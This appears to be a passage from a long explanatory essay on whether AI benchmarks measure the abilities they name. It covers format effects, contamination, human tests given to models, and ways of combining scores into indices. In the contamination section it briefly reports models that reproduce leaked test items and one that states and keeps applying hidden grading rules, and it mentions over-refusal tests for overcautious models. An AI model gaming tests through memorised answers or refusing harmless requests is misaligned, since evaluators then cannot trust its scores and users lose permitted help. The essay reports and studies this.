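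A test has face validity if it looks like it measures the intended ability, but this is weak evidence that it does. Thurstone and Thurstone's task of marking large numbers looked like a test of number ability but barely measured it.

Gaps in coverage can also be hard to spot. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME mathematics contest, which bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how it copes with larger numbers. ADeLe's demand ratings predict success on other benchmark questions, but predicting success at a job is much harder.

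### Two abilities in two formats

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing several abilities in several formats and comparing the correlations between all the tests. In an invented example, many models take two tests of reasoning and two of attention. For each ability, one test uses multiple-choice questions and the other is a game.

| | Reasoning, questions | Reasoning, game | Attention, questions | Attention, game |
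| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning, questions | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning, game | 0.75 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Attention, questions | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Attention, game | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1 |

The reasoning track passes. Its two tests correlate at 0.75 despite their different formats, and neither correlates as strongly with any test of attention.

The attention track does not measure attention, because its two tests, a set of questions and a game, correlate at only 0.35. The attention questions correlate more strongly with the reasoning questions (0.60), and the attention game with the reasoning game (0.55). A model's attention score therefore depends more on how well it handles each test's format than on anything the two tests share.

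A tester who had only the multiple-choice tests would miss this. The two tracks would correlate at 0.60, which looks like a general factor. Some of the strong correlations between AI benchmarks may also come from shared formats. For example, all 19 question sets that Kearns analysed were multiple-choice.

Real benchmarks don't come in such tidy sets, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, and compared the resulting model rankings. They excluded eight benchmarks because these barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

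Reasoning and knowledge were hard to tell apart. A reasoning benchmark often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also tested whether giving a model a separate ability score for each of two benchmarks predicted its answers to individual questions better than one shared score. Separate scores raised the AUROC of the predictions by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, but by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark.

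Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before calculating the correlations between tests. Abilities that rise together across models would produce strongly correlated scores even if every test measured its own ability perfectly, so the correlations are less damaging than they look.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), sharing a format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests in which a model writes a free reply and another AI model grades it.

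Individual benchmarks can also be misnamed. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark for which companies report results when they release a new commercial model.

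The data did support some distinctions between abilities. Researchers designed tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) to catch overcautious models that would score well on ordinary refusal tests. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal, and using separate ability scores for the two improved predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. A new track can pass this kind of check if it measures something existing tests miss.

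### How often do benchmark authors check?

Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmark authors deal with validity. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and recorded how each defined, tested and scored its subject.

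| What the paper did | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35% |
| Compared models with people | 32% |
| Reported statistical tests or uncertainty | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested because they were for concepts, such as harmlessness, that have no agreed meaning. Some of the evidence of validity was also weak, since the 53% includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

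The percentages are approximate. Pairs of reviewers coded 46 of the papers separately, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review.

A benchmark can be valid for a narrow claim without being valid for a broader one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics problems. They are more cautious about treating the score as evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They suggest rating how much of each skill a problem requires, as Zhou and colleagues do.

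The two main track frameworks partly meet these standards. Both define each ability and divide it into parts. But Hendrycks and colleagues report scores without margins of error, and neither framework yet includes evidence that different tests of the same track agree.

### Contamination

A model trained on a test's questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four base models, which are trained on text but not yet turned into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one benchmark question, and could keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same test word for word, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced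 9%.

Marking every leaked question wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is too harsh to give a good estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. Under this rule, ERNIE could not score above 4% on HumanEval however well it wrote code. Its real ability probably lies between the two averages.

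The signs are subtler in finished assistants. One programming task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from Moonshot AI, to list its instructions, it included ranges for all four voices. The instructions gave no ranges, but the hidden tests checked exactly those. Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so this could have been a good guess. But the model stated hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after they had edited the task to contradict it, which is much harder to explain as guessing.

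Contamination doesn't always change which model ranks higher. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the scores of 47 public models on four benchmarks with their scores on reworded versions. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places, apparently because contamination had raised every model's scores by similar amounts. However, the models came from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and uneven leakage does change rankings. A model deliberately trained on the GSM8K test fell 17 places when scored on the reworded questions.

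A stable ranking is also less useful for a track framework than for a leaderboard. If every model gains ten points in mathematics from leaked questions but none on a private attention test, the models keep their order. However, their mathematics scores all rise relative to human scores, and part of the gap between the two tracks in every profile comes from the leak. The "Definition of AGI" has the same problem, because a leak can push a model over a fixed pass mark.

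To guard against models that have trained on the test questions, Burnell and colleagues want private questions, while Hendrycks and colleagues want graders to reword questions or use similar new ones. Rewording needs care because it can change the difficulty. On HellaSwag, even models that had not trained on the test scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items. Rewording would also miss a model trained on the reworded versions, although Xiao and Cheng caught such models with newly written questions.

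New, private questions are therefore the best defence, but not a complete one. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers try to improve on the same benchmark, they gradually select methods that suit it, even if nobody leaks a question.

### Wording and format

If a test measures an ability, the form of its questions shouldn't affect scores much. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that reordering the answer options alone could lower accuracy on MMLU by up to 13%.

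The answer format can change which model ranks first. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same text puzzles, modelled on Raven's matrices, first with eight answers to choose from and then with none. When the models had to write their own answers, GPT-5's score rose from 54% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast's from 69% to 55.5%. This moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first. A handful of people who tried the puzzles averaged 43% with the options and 44% without.

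The settings may explain part of the reversal. Haznitrama and colleagues had turned off extended reasoning for Claude and Grok on these puzzles. They found separately that turning it off tends to raise multiple-choice scores but has no consistent effect on written answers, perhaps because long reasoning gives a model more chances to reason its way to a wrong option when it is choosing from a list. Whatever the cause, seeing only one format would mislead a user about which model reasons best.

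Kearns argues from the law of large numbers that many measurements of an ability can give a reliable estimate even if each one is flawed. This works only if the flaws are unrelated. If multiple-choice questions add five points to a model's score, the average of ten multiple-choice tests is also five points too high. Averaging across several formats, as DeepMind's protocol would allow, should remove much of the effect.

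### Items that need several abilities

Hardly any question requires just one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their theory-of-mind items also require general knowledge, and that following a film requires hearing, vision and working memory. Suppose a planning problem involves reading a map, doing some arithmetic and making a plan, and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each part right. It will solve 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of such problems. Reporting 73% as its planning score would understate its planning ability, because it gets the planning part right 90% of the time.

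The type of mistake a model makes can help identify why it failed. Haznitrama and colleagues separated failures of basic skills, such as misreading a picture, from failures of the ability they wanted to test. In their box-searching task, a model that names a box that doesn't exist has failed to read the grid or follow the instructions. A model that reopens a box it has already found empty has lost track of the search. Weaker models made more of the reading mistakes, and stronger models made more of the tracking mistakes.

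Even this distinction can be unclear. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on the image version, but 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. Trouble reading the picture seems at least as likely an explanation, since a model that misreads which box it opened will also reopen the wrong boxes.

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the extra skills separately. A tester could first check that a model can name the boxes in a picture, then compare scores on the search task only among models that can. This makes a test battery longer and more expensive, but without the check, developers may respond to a low score by fixing the wrong thing.

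### Strengths that hide weaknesses

A high score can mislead too. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system relies on a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another. They worry that people will mistake this for real breadth and misjudge how close AGI is.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is a long context window used in place of lasting memory. An assistant can seem to remember a project because the software puts all the earlier conversations and documents into its prompt each time. They object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. If a project adds 20,000 tokens a day, it fills a million-token window in 50 days. The software then has to drop or summarise some of the material, a problem that a one-afternoon test would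 not detect.

Web search can similarly stand in for recall, hiding the fact that a model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues think it also hides a more important weakness, the lack of a private memory that the system updates with experience. For example, a search engine can't find what a user said yesterday unless someone stored it.

One reply draws on Burnell and colleagues' principle of testing what a system does, however it does it. On this view, a system that remembers everything a user needs has the ability, and calling its method a contortion assumes that memory has to work as it does in people. The reply is reasonable up to a point, because people also use strengths to make up for weaknesses, and someone who relies on a diary can still be a good planner.

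But a workaround usually has a limit, and a behavioural test can find it without assuming anything about mechanisms. The tester can lengthen the delay, add more material before the question, or ask about details that earlier summaries probably left out. A system that still succeeds deserves credit for memory, and one that fails after 50 days has a weakness that matters to users. The disagreement is therefore partly about how demanding the test should be.

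### Tools and whole systems

Tools make this problem worse because they can change which ability a test measures. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test whole systems, partly because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. Testing the model alone would also provide little information about the product that people use. The researchers add that the human brain also consists of connected modules, so having parts is no reason to test an AI system piece by piece.

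They admit that the same model seems more intelligent when it has better software around it, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 with and without preserved reasoning showed that the effect can be large.

The other problem with allowing tools is that they can replace the ability being tested. If a system can look up historical events online, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its ability to search. Burnell and colleagues think evaluators have to decide for each test which tools to allow.

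The protocol requires giving people the same tools as the models. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't ensure that the score measures the ability the track is named after. If people and models can all search the web, the percentile ranks them by how well they search. It would be better to report two scores, one with tools and one without, wherever a tool could substitute for the ability being tested. This is possible only if the developer lets evaluators switch the tools off.

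Search also creates a new kind of contamination, which *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides into three levels. A search may return links that reveal which benchmark a question comes from, pages that give away some of the question's context, or a page that contains both the question and its answer, which the agent can then copy. Keeping a question out of the training data doesn't help if the agent can find the answer online during the test, so tests that allow web access need private questions even more than other tests do.

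### Human tests given to models

Psychologists have spent decades checking the validity of tests such as the Wechsler scales. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave those tests to ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (Galatzer-Levy later co-wrote DeepMind's framework.) They turned the test items into prompts, and two clinical psychologists scored the answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29. They left out a task that requires moving real blocks and all the tests of processing speed, so they couldn't calculate a full IQ.

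Most of the models scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension. On perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at the 10th percentile, and the other five models that could take images were below the 1st. GPT-4o scored 141 on the verbal scale and 58 on the perceptual one, where the average person scores 100. Only about 0.2% of people have a gap that large. These models are long out of date, but the study shows that a human test can work differently when a model takes it.

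Digit recall is the clearest case. People hear the digits once and have to remember them, but the models had the digits in the prompt while they answered. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge this advantage for several of the converted tests. All ten models repeated nine digits, which about 18% of people in that age group can do. Even Gemini Nano, a model small enough to run on a phone, did so. But Nano could reverse only three digits, which almost anyone can do, and it failed every item that involved sorting letters and numbers, so its repetition of the digits was probably closer to copying than to remembering.

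Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that AI models' scores on human tests don't have their usual meaning. They compare giving AI these tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists fitted each test's statistical model to a particular human population, which doesn't include AI models. The ability a test measures in people may also take a different form in a machine, or not exist there.

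The formal requirement is measurement invariance. In a simple model, a test-taker's result on one item is

result = starting level + loading × ability + error.

If the item is invariant, a person and an AI model with the same ability have the same chance of each result. In this simple statistical model, that requires the starting level and the loading to be the same for both groups. A leaked question breaks invariance by raising the starting level for AI models, because one that has memorised the answer does well whatever its ability. Repeating digits breaks invariance through the loading, because the ten AI models all got the maximum even though they differed greatly on other working memory tasks, so their scores on the item did not vary with their ability.

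Most of the direct evidence comes from personality questionnaires, and it is discouraging. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study in which three models took a standard questionnaire for five personality traits. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits as people's answers do. Scores can also vary with the language of the test. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave models psychological scales in English and seven other languages, and scores on 43 of the 112 subscales differed from the English ones by 5% to 20%. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which covers tests of sexism, racism and morality, concludes that such tests, in their original form, may not be suitable for models.

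Ability tests should be less vulnerable to this problem. A model can't solve a matrix puzzle by agreeing with everything, and correctly answering an unseen problem is an achievement however the model does it. Comparing models with people also doesn't require claiming that they think alike. If a model outperforms 99% of adults on new arithmetic problems, it is better at those problems than they are, even if it works in a completely different way. Burnell and colleagues need only this kind of claim for their percentiles.

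Psychologists' other inferences from a score don't automatically carry over to models. In people, digit recall helps predict performance on other memory tasks, but in the models that Hou and colleagues tested, its correlation with n-back, another memory task, was close to zero. Each such inference needs new evidence from models. The two positions are compatible to this extent, and Olawale Salaudeen is a co-author of both *A Definition of AGI* and the paper by Sühr and colleagues.

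That evidence is hard to collect because invariance tests need a sample from a clearly defined population. Sühr and colleagues note that nobody has even settled whether one model counts as an individual or a population.

A simpler check, which needs far fewer models, is whether the questions that people find hardest are also the hardest for models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the order of difficulty for models can match much of the order for people, but that the degree of match varies widely between subjects and tests. A framework that compares models with people would therefore need this check on each track separately.

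## How should track scores be combined?

Even if every track measured the ability it is named after, people would still want to know which of two systems is better overall. An evaluator can average the track scores, use a formula that penalises imbalance, treat the scores as evidence about one underlying ability, or publish them without a total.

No single formula suits every kind of work. The right choice depends mostly on compensability, the extent to which a high score on one track can offset a low score on another. Suppose one system succeeds at 90% of reasoning steps and 10% of memory steps, while a second succeeds at 50% of each. If half of a user's tasks need only reasoning and the other half only memory, both systems complete half of the tasks. But if every task needs both, and failures are independent, the first system completes 9% of them (0.9 × 0.1) and the second completes 25%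 (0.5 × 0.5).

### Averages and their weights

An average assumes that abilities add up at a fixed exchange rate. The "Definition of AGI" sets the rate at one to one between its ten domains. In this invented example, changing the rate changes the winner:

| | Reasoning | Memory | Vision | Average, equal weights | Average, reasoning 60%, others 20% each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 72 |
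| Model B | 60 | 70 | 60 | 63 | 62 |

If memory and vision share the remaining weight equally, the models tie when reasoning has 40% of the weight. Model B scores higher when reasoning has less than that, and Model A scores higher when it has more.

The way abilities are divided into tracks also affects how much each ability counts toward the total. The "Definition" counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as separate domains, so long-term memory gets 20 of the 100 points. Merging the two into one domain, scored at their average, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

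In 2026, revisions to a real index had a similar effect, erasing one model's lead over another. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a weighted average of test scores called the Intelligence Index. The June version gave half the weight to three tests of models working as agents, and only 6% to the science questions in GPQA (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company then revised the index repeatedly around the release of GPT-6 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Astra initially trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 61 to 66. Four days later, new tests had replaced GPQA and Astra trailed by 55 to 57. Three days after that, another revision left both models at 53.

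Artificial Analysis reports that on one test in the last revision, Astra completed 41.6% of 657 office workflows without breaking a rule, compared with 32.1% for Fable. The revisions were reasonable, since GPQA no longer separated the best models and the share of hidden test material rose from 20% to 45%. But changing the tests erased a five-point lead in a week. The tied scores also don't reflect cost, which is $3.26 per task for Astra and $7.63 for Fable.

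An average is easiest to defend when the weights come from actual use. A company that knows what share of its requests involve coding, translation and search can use those shares as weights, and the average then estimates how much of its work the model will get right. An average that weights ten domains equally can't be read this way, but it is good enough for tracking whether models are becoming broader, as long as the list of domains stays the same.

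### Penalising imbalance

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, the researcher Fares Fourati objects that an average lets a system look general even if it completely lacks memory or reasoning. Fourati uses the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent p. For n scores it is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

The lower the exponent, the more the weak scores pull the result down. These are the main special cases:

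| p | Name | Scores of 90 and 10 | Scores of 50 and 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 | 50 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | 50 |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 10 | 50 |

At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, replaces it. If every task requires every ability and failures are independent, the geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as their success rates.

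Fourati's proposed score averages the means M(p) over all exponents from p = −1 to p = 1, calculated as the area under the curve of M(p) divided by the width of that range. For track scores of 90 and 10, it is about 31.5. Fourati leaves out the minimum because it would change only when the weakest track improved.

On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% (its total in the first version of the "Definition") to 24%. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shrinks from 31 percentage points to 17, though GPT-5 still scores more than three times as high as GPT-4.

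Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, citing evidence that weak working memory can limit reasoning. This evidence supports some penalty for imbalance. Fourati also cites the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one cognitive test to do well on others. This is less relevant, because abilities can correlate across people whether or not strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

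#### What to do with a zero

A single zero score makes the geometric mean, and every mean with a negative exponent, zero. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, the floor. The size of the floor greatly affects the combined score. The table uses GPT-5's current domain scores (90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30), which average 57.

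| Replacement for the zero | Geometric mean | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 22% |
| One millionth of full marks | 15% | 23% |
| 1% of full marks | 39% | 36% |
| 5% of full marks | 45% | 44% |

No test could justify choosing one of these rows over another. The "Definition" awards whole points, so the lowest score above zero in any domain is 10%. The system earned no points for memory, so its true level could be 1% or one millionth, and the choice between them changes the area by 13 percentage points.

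The paper isn't consistent about the floor either. Its main formula sets the floor at 10⁻⁶ on a scale from 0 to 100, which would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10%. The published figure of 16% matches the appendix's floor of one millionth of full marks, or 10⁻⁴ on the same scale.

The penalty can also be extreme. With the published floor, a system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth gets about 38%, slightly less than a system that scores 40% in every domain. This order may be right for work that constantly needs the missing ability, but it is hard to accept as a general ranking, because the first system would be far more useful for most other work.

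Dividing an ability into smaller parts can create new zeros. GPT-5 scores 70% on reasoning but zero on adaptation, one of that domain's five parts. Fourati calculates an unweighted geometric mean of about 5% for the five parts and treats this as a sign that the 24% is still optimistic. But earning the one point available for adaptation would raise that mean to 87%. A measure this sensitive to a single point mostly shows which parts scored zero, which the profile already shows.

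#### Does the measure agree with other tests?

Fourati cites agreement with difficult benchmarks as support for these scores. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

These matches are weak evidence because the percentages measure different things. A score of 18% on ARC-AGI-2 means the model solved 18% of a particular set of puzzles, which the designers could have made easier or harder. Any strict formula will give weak models low scores, and some hard benchmark will usually give them similar ones. The paper also uses a different benchmark for each model. Its later results don't match as well, since Gemini 3 Pro gets 67% on the new measure but 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. By April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko,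 2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 85% on the same puzzles.

In a second test, Fourati applied the measure to 17 benchmarks and four models from 2025. The benchmarks cover science, mathematics, coding, images, video and long documents. Fourati reports an area of 67% for Gemini 3 Pro. The other figures here follow from the benchmark scores in the paper:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Area under the curve |
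| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67 | 61 | 67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 40 | 11 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42 | 17 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36 | 7 | 33 |

GPT-5.1 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the ordinary average but behind it on the other three measures. The main reason is ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. The average partly hides this real weakness, so a measure that ranks GPT-5.1 lower is working as intended here.

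But small changes in very low scores can have too much influence. Raising GPT-5.1 from 1.0% to 1.6% on MathArena Apex, a set of difficult contest problems, would add about 1.5 points to its area. The same 0.6-point gain on the easier AIME contest, where it scored 94%, would add only about 0.02 points. A lucky answer on a very hard test could therefore increase the area more than a solid improvement elsewhere.

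Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends publishing the average alongside the stricter score. A large gap between the two is a useful warning that the average hides something. However, the stricter score is harder than the average to defend as a percentage of progress toward AGI.

### Estimating one underlying ability

Both kinds of mean require every system to have taken the same tests, which is rarely true of AI models. Item response theory was developed for exams in which students answer different questions. It estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, using the questions that more than one test-taker answered.

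Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. A model's expected score follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as in ADeLe:

1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises from there.

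Two models that took different benchmarks can be compared through a third model that took both. Suppose Model A scored 80% on an easy benchmark, Model B scored 50% on a hard one, and a third model scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the third model's capability must be about 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the difficulties are about 20 points apart. If we set them at 130 and 150, Model A's capability is 130 + ln(0.8/0.2)/0.1, or about 144, and Model B's is 150. Model B is therefore stronger, despite its lower percentage score.

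#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI, where several of them work, maintains the resulting index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index used 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more in July.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current version calculates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. It reports the average and a 90% interval for each model. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the extremes carry little information. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum.

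In late November 2026, the highest ECI was 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. The model GPT-5.2 scored 155. It ranked second of 151 models when OpenAI released it in December 2025, but less than a year later it was tied for 44th of 242. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

Small differences between models are often uncertain. OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6 (interval 142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so the data don't clearly establish which model is better.

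Ho and colleagues summarize a model's capability in one number for simplicity, though they say one number can't really capture it. Their estimates still track time horizons, measured by the evaluation group METR, more closely than a typical benchmark does. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a given chance of completing, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes people. Estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

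#### What the single scale leaves out

The ECI gives more weight to benchmarks that are more informative about general capability. For example, ARC-AGI and the coding test WeirdML have the same difficulty in the index, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. So a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. If both were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much in estimating the capability of a model near 145.4.

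This is sensible for measuring what the benchmarks have in common, but it gives little weight to distinctive tracks. If scores on a new memory test barely correlated with scores on the other benchmarks, the fit would give the test a shallow slope, and the test would hardly affect the index. A model could then have a serious memory problem and still get a high ECI. The index also leaves out any ability for which Epoch AI has no benchmark.

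The size of a gap on the scale also depends partly on convention. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions create these intervals, much as they do for IQ. If Epoch AI replaced its S-shaped curve with another, the models might keep nearly the same order while the gaps between them changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than a claim that one improvement was twice as large as another.

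#### Between one number and a profile

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. To calculate the first two, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in that subject. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

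These indices can show where a model is relatively strong. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better at software than their general ECI would predict. But the indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch AI scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

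*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, goes further and estimates four abilities at once. It also includes people, who don't fit well on a single scale with AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI puzzles and near chance on GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups.

The four abilities were fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. Using four abilities predicted missing scores much better than using one. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family usually improves on the last.

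The study also offers a rare direct test of compensability, meaning whether a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The first model allowed this by adding the abilities together. The second required every ability at once by multiplying the chances of success, but its fitting did not converge. A compromise between the two models predicted less accurately than simple addition.

This favours compensation only slightly, because the data were sparse and a benchmark's total combines many questions. If some questions need only knowledge and others only reasoning, a model can make up for points lost on one kind with points on the other, even if neither ability can compensate for the other within a single question. A proper test would require answers to individual questions that each need several abilities.

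A single statistical scale is the best of these methods for ranking many models that have taken different tests and for following progress over years, but it isn't suitable for deciding whether a system has every ability that general intelligence requires.

### Publishing the profile

Burnell and colleagues don't propose an overall score. They would publish a system's percentile among people on each of the ten faculties and check whether it passes a threshold on all ten.

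That threshold combines scores by taking the minimum, because a system is above the median on every faculty exactly when its lowest percentile is above 50. High scores on some faculties can't make up for a low score on another. This makes sense if general intelligence means having no serious gaps, and it avoids the arbitrary floor, because a system with a zero fails.

The minimum is very sensitive to error, though, so with small human samples, a system that is above every median can easily appear to fall below one. Evaluators should therefore report the uncertainty of the lowest score in particular.

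A profile can rank two systems without a total score if one is at least as good as the other on every track. In Fourati's data, Gemini 3 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 17 benchmarks, so no choice of positive weights or exponent could reverse their order. Gemini 3 Pro also beats GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 16 benchmarks and narrowly loses to both on the other, a coding test, so only extreme weights would put either of them ahead.

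Most close comparisons won't be this clear. If two systems were equally strong overall and their differences on ten tracks were random, one would lead on all ten in only about one pair in 512. When neither does, anyone choosing between them needs weights or minimum scores, and a published profile lets them set their own. A hospital that wants an assistant to follow patients over several months could require a minimum memory score and choose the cheapest system that meets it, while a translation agency could ignore the memory track.

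## What do track profiles show about current frontier models?

No 2026 model has a full ten-domain or ten-faculty profile, so anyone who wants to choose a model by its weakest track has to rely on narrower comparisons. The most detailed recent one is Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. It measures how consistently models answer easy questions.

### Humanity's First Exam

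In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, including Burnell, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the ones in front with no steam rising from them.

The exam's list of skills comes from known AI failures rather than from psychology. Kelly and colleagues collected silly AI mistakes from social media, expanded them into 500 trial questions, and sorted the skills involved into 23 kinds, 20 of which appear in the final exam. Some of these skills resemble DeepMind's faculties. "Constraint satisfaction", for example, includes following instructions that go against a model's usual way of answering, which is close to inhibitory control.

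The team then wrote new questions. Each question had to test one skill, be easy to solve, and make a wrong answer look absurd. At least one of five models from earlier in 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam has 136 families, each made up of one of these questions and three close variations.

The main score is the share of families in which a model answers each of the four questions correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that each model had six tries at every question, without web search or code. The usual formula then gives the chance that four tries picked from the six are all correct. If one of the six is wrong, only five of the 15 possible picks avoid it, so a single wrong answer cuts the credit for that family to a third.

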